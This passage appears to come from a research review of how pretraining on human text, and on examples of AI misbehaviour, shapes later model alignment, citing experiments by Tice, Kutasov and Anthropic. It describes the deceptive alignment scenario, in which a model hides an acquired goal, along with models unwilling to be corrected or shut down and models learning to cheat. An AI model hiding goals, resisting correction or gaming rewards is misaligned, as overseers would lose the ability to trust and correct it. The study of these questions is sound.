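Many researchers take a position between Barnett's optimism and Yudkowsky's warning. They think imitating human text gives a model human concepts and a rough set of human tendencies, which later training has to correct and strengthen. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports part of this view, arguing that current systems have to learn very early what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "harmlessness". The systems could understand these words without caring about honesty or harmlessness, but the concepts are at least available when developers begin to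 train their behaviour.

The order may matter a good deal, because a capable model that acquires an unwanted goal early in post-training might then hide it, as in the deceptive alignment scenario. A model that started post-training with tendencies close to the intended ones would have less opportunity to acquire such a goal. Tice and colleagues give this as a reason to improve pretraining, but they have not tested it.

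In a more ambitious version, the system's initial understanding of human values only has to be good enough for the system to help correct it. A research assistant with a rough idea of human values might understand that people want honesty from it, want to be able to shut it down, and cannot fully describe their own values. It would then have reason to keep learning what they want. This works only if the system is already willing to be corrected, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not learn that willingness from ordinary web text about AI.

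Several experiments favour the intermediate view, that imitation helps shape a model's conduct but is not sufficient. Tice, Li and Kutasov and their colleagues found that documents used to train models before post-training still affected them afterwards, which suggests that imitation does shape conduct. In Anthropic's experiments, documents about the constitution, carefully written conversations and reinforcement learning each added to the benefit of the others, which suggests that imitation is not enough by itself.

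Examples of bad behaviour in the training data can also help. After post-training, the model trained on extra examples of AI systems behaving badly chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Their examples of good behaviour also often described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. Adding such examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI from the data. Human moral writing, which is full of temptation and wrongdoing, may be valuable for the same reason.

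The starting point can also be set late in base-model training. Tice and colleagues trained another model with their good examples added only in a short extra stage at the end. After post-training, it chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such examples throughout. Developers can therefore train a model they already have on this kind of text, and choose its content.

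That choice brings back the problem of deciding which human tendencies are mistakes. Anthropic corrects its models towards a constitution that people at the company are responsible for, rather than towards an average of what everyone has written. The constitution gives critics of pure imitation the standard they wanted from outside the data, but the people who wrote it have to defend it.

Later training can also make a model worse. Post-training slightly raised the rate of bad choices in the model that had read good examples, apparently because its safety data dealt mostly with misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the AI. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most language models of the time were fairly well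 aligned, and that it was a close call whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person, but he was still very worried about future systems.
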